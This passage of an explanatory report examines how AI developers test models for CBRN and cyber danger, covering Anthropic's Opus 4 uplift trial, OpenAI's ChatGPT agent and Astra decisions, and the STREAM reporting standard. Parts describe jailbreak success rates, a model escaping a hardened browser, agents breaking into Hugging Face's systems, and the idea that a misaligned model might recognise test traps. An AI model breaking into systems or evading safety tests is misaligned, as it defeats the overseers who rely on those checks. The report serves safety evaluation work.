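They would also set an earlier limit for CBRN weapons than for cyberattacks, because physical defences usually take longer to build than software patches. And they argue that some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards, since in early 2025 people could get around nearly all safeguards.

Caution costs money and delays useful work. In 2026 OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work, including work by defenders. But when the potential harm is severe, even a small chance that a model is dangerous can justify the expense. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million a year and prevent $2 billion of expected harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the chance of danger exceeds 2.5%. If the harm were only $100 million, the chance would have to exceed 50%.

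A margin can also be too wide. With 10,000 people in each group, a rise from 10% to 11% would be statistically significant but small. Raman and colleagues would use small gains as a reason to test more broadly or in more depth. They don't want developers to treat every detectable gain as intolerable, because that would penalise those who measure carefully.

### The case for harder tests

Many current tests are too easy to settle whether a model is dangerous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models mostly scored below experts on public multiple-choice tests related to biological risk in early 2023, but had since clearly passed them on most of these tests. A sceptic can still object that knowing facts isn't the same as making an experiment work. If a model can also troubleshoot experiments, the sceptic can reply that a beginner wouldn't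 know what to ask, or couldn't manage without a professional laboratory.

Each objection may be right. But if developers build a harder test only after a model passes the last one, a dangerous model could arrive before anyone has a test that would convince the people who must approve costly safeguards.

One solution is to choose a result that nearly everyone would accept as showing that the threshold has been reached, then design a trial to test for it. In one proposed trial, non-experts would try to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000, three months and a secure laboratory set up like a garage lab, and anyone who succeeded would earn a large reward. Active Site has run a trial that did part of this.

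Even for this trial, people would need to agree beforehand on what success rate would be alarming, since some might say 5% and others 50%. If both groups often succeeded, the model would be adding little, and society would have a serious problem that safeguards on the model couldn't fix. The trial would also be slow and expensive, so developers need a quicker, cheaper test that can trigger safeguards in the meantime. Otherwise, the demand for better proof becomes a reason to delay them.

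The case for harder tests depends on failure on an easy test being fairly good evidence that a model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart would accept that evidence only if the testers had first brought out the model's full ability, and nobody can be sure that they have.

### Choosing the date of the next test

Many safety frameworks rely on a safety buffer, in which weaker warning signs appear before the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this buffer may be shorter than expected or may not exist. A developer should therefore plan its tests around the fastest plausible rate of progress.

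Suppose a developer's best model can complete hacking tasks that take a person four hours, and the threshold is 16 hours, which is two doublings away. At AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months per doubling, the developer's models would reach the threshold in 16 months. At the later estimate of 4.7 months, they would reach it in just over nine months, so an annual test would be too late.

New evidence can also change a verdict before the planned date. By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents during hacking tests had made the company less certain.

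### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. If it could, the model would need stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3.

In one of its main tests, an uplift trial, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans.

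| Group | Average score | Compared with the internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had judged that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was under that limit, and every participant made at least one critical mistake. Anthropic still considered the result too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

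The small group sizes support that decision, because the true ratio for Opus 4 could plausibly be above 2.8. If the ± figures are standard deviations among nine people, the plausible range is about 1.7 to 3.6. If they are 95% margins, it is about 1.4 to 4.4.

If scores stop at 100%, the trial could have cleared the model or left the question open, but it couldn't have shown significant additional risk by Anthropic's own definition. Anthropic associated that level of risk with uplift of at least five times, or a raw gain of at least 0.8. Even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high as the internet group's, a gain of 0.75.

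According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards for Opus 4 because the model performed clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some outside specialists also found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

The expert baselines were less useful. On the virology troubleshooting test, the older model, Sonnet 3.7, had already outscored the experts. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 and Sonnet 3.7 beat them on 18, both below the threshold of 27. A developer relying on those questions alone would have concluded that Opus 4 was slightly less dangerous than Sonnet 3.7.

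Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards and said it might remove them if more testing showed they were unnecessary. It released Sonnet 4 without them. The evidence for that decision was weaker than the ratio of 1.70 suggests, because the trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable, and the model's scores on two long virology tasks, 55% and 63.5%, fell in a range where Anthropic's rule called for more evaluation. Anthropic planned further testing but didn't expect it to change the conclusion.

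Few other developers had comparable evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that Anthropic was the only one of seven companies that had reported a human uplift trial.

Anthropic faced another borderline case in June 2026, when it treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel ones. It called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Under the 2025 default, Anthropic would have had to show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, which is difficult when the judgment is unclear.

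### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI describes a similar precaution in *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for a model released in July 2025. The company treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI's test results were mixed. Every model it tested on virology troubleshooting beat the average human score of 40%, but the new agent did no better than earlier models. On a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. OpenAI had previously reported 43% for o3 on this test, but the score fell when OpenAI did more to remove leaked answers. The older score would have made o3 seem to match a typical expert.

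SecureBio also gave the agent ten very hard questions that required thorough literature searches. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. That gap probably exaggerates the overall improvement, because SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong. But searching obscure papers is useful to an attacker, so the gain was still worth taking seriously.

Seven specialists who tried the model saw substantial potential to help people with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

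The prior-model baseline mattered most, but OpenAI considered more than the size of the agent's improvement over the last model. Its earlier models were already close to High, and it reasoned that several gains could together carry a model over the threshold even if each looked minor. This is a sensible answer to risk creep, but OpenAI may have restricted a model that was still below the threshold, and such a precaution can last a long time. According to the *GPT-5.6 August update*, OpenAI was still treating new models as High in biology and chemistry in August 2026, and by then in cybersecurity too.

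### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI acted on a suspicion about its Astra model and later confirmed it. When the company announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, it had only a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

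A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction, regardless of what people or other models can do. OpenAI therefore couldn't discount Astra's abilities on the grounds that ordinary software is full of flaws or that a rival's model could exploit them too. Astra's attacks on real, well-defended software were more direct evidence than its large jump in ability over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High.

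Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these and also found two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

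OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the delays to its training. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, restarting it on 28 August. It was responding partly to the Astra results and partly to an incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. But if it had waited for a firm verdict on Astra before tightening security, it would have spent another three and a half weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

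### How an outsider can judge a published report

Outsiders see only what a developer publishes, so a good test and a poor one can look alike. The STREAM standard gives them 28 criteria in six categories for checking whether a report contains enough detail to judge the test. It covers chemical and biological tests, but McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

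In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For most tests, two analysts independently checked each criterion, and all three authors then settled any disagreements. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

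Some of the missing details would have changed how readers saw the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. In its report on o3, OpenAI used an easier version of the virology test, with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later found that o3 scored 44% and o1 35% on the harder version, so the identical scores in OpenAI's report were probably due to the easier test.

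The same questions are useful for *Path to Astra*, in which OpenAI argued that Astra was Critical. It is an update rather than a full system card, and OpenAI promised more detail at release, so some gaps are to be expected.

| STREAM category | What OpenAI gave | What its text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Both conditions for Critical, and two ways the model could cause harm | Which test results would have ruled Critical in or out |
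| Test construction | 20 recent serious flaws, chosen to avoid leaked answers | How the experts chose their targets and judged success |
| Elicitation | Results for the less restricted access meant for defenders | The exact model version, prompts and tools |
| Performance | 100% on ExploitBench, and a large lead on the new flaws | Number of runs and uncertainty |
| Baseline | GPT-5.6 Sol | How long human experts would take, or why that isn't needed |
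| Interpretation | A clear verdict linked to the tests | What would prove it wrong, and whether anyone at OpenAI disagreed |

Most of these gaps matter little to the verdict that Astra is dangerous. A working attack on a well-defended browser proves that the model can carry one out, however many attempts it took. An outsider might still question whether Astra meets the "many" in the threshold, because OpenAI describes only one browser and one operating system in detail. If OpenAI was wrong to decide that the threshold had been reached, it erred on the side of caution.

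The gaps matter more for OpenAI's other conclusion, that Astra's safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would succeed at least once nearly 60% of the time. OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring, so the overall protection should be better, but a reader can't calculate by how much.

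Astra also never tried to break into nearby systems in tests designed to tempt it, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of them. Readers need to know the number of tests to interpret Astra's result, because zero attempts in 20 tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and zero in 300 with a rate of up to about 1%. Barnett and Thiergart would add that such tests can catch a misaligned model but can't prove that a model is aligned, because a misaligned model might recognise the trap.

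STREAM checks how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could describe a poor test perfectly. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* suggests asking who the attacker is, what they can already do, which obstacle the model removes, and which obstacles remain. Outsiders cannot check some claims at all. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of OpenAI's July 2025 system card, argues that the company's standard for High security is so vague that no outsider could disprove a claim to have met it. In such cases, a statement from an independent body that has seen the evidence is worth more than a longer report.

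### Signs that existing risk is standing in for evidence

Raman and colleagues state that unmitigated risk in a field can't by itself justify an equally careless approach to evaluating models. Developers rarely make that argument openly, so readers have to look for it in how they describe and choose their tests. Several signs should prompt further questions:

- The developer reports "no significant uplift" but doesn't name the baseline, its date or the tools people could use.
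- It says the information is already available, but nobody has measured how often people succeed with it.
- It says that people make the same mistakes as the model, but gives no error rate for people.
- It cites a rival's model as equally dangerous without testing both under similar conditions.
- It finds no difference between two groups, but leaves out their size and the confidence interval.
- It uses a shorter test or less elicitation because the field is already dangerous.
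- It moves the threshold, or drops a test, after the model has passed it.

None of these proves bad faith. A company may leave out details for security reasons, and a test can stop being informative as models improve. Anthropic's threshold for the virology troubleshooting test was the experts' average score, which Sonnet 3.7 had already passed without needing stronger safeguards. When Opus 4 passed it too, Anthropic said the test no longer distinguished between models and relied on other evidence, including the uplift trial. That is reasonable if the other evidence is at least as demanding as the test it replaced.

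A developer that changes a threshold after seeing the result should publish the verdict under both the old threshold and the new one. If the model reaches the old threshold but not the new one, the developer should keep the stronger safeguards until someone without a stake in the release has checked the reasons for the change.
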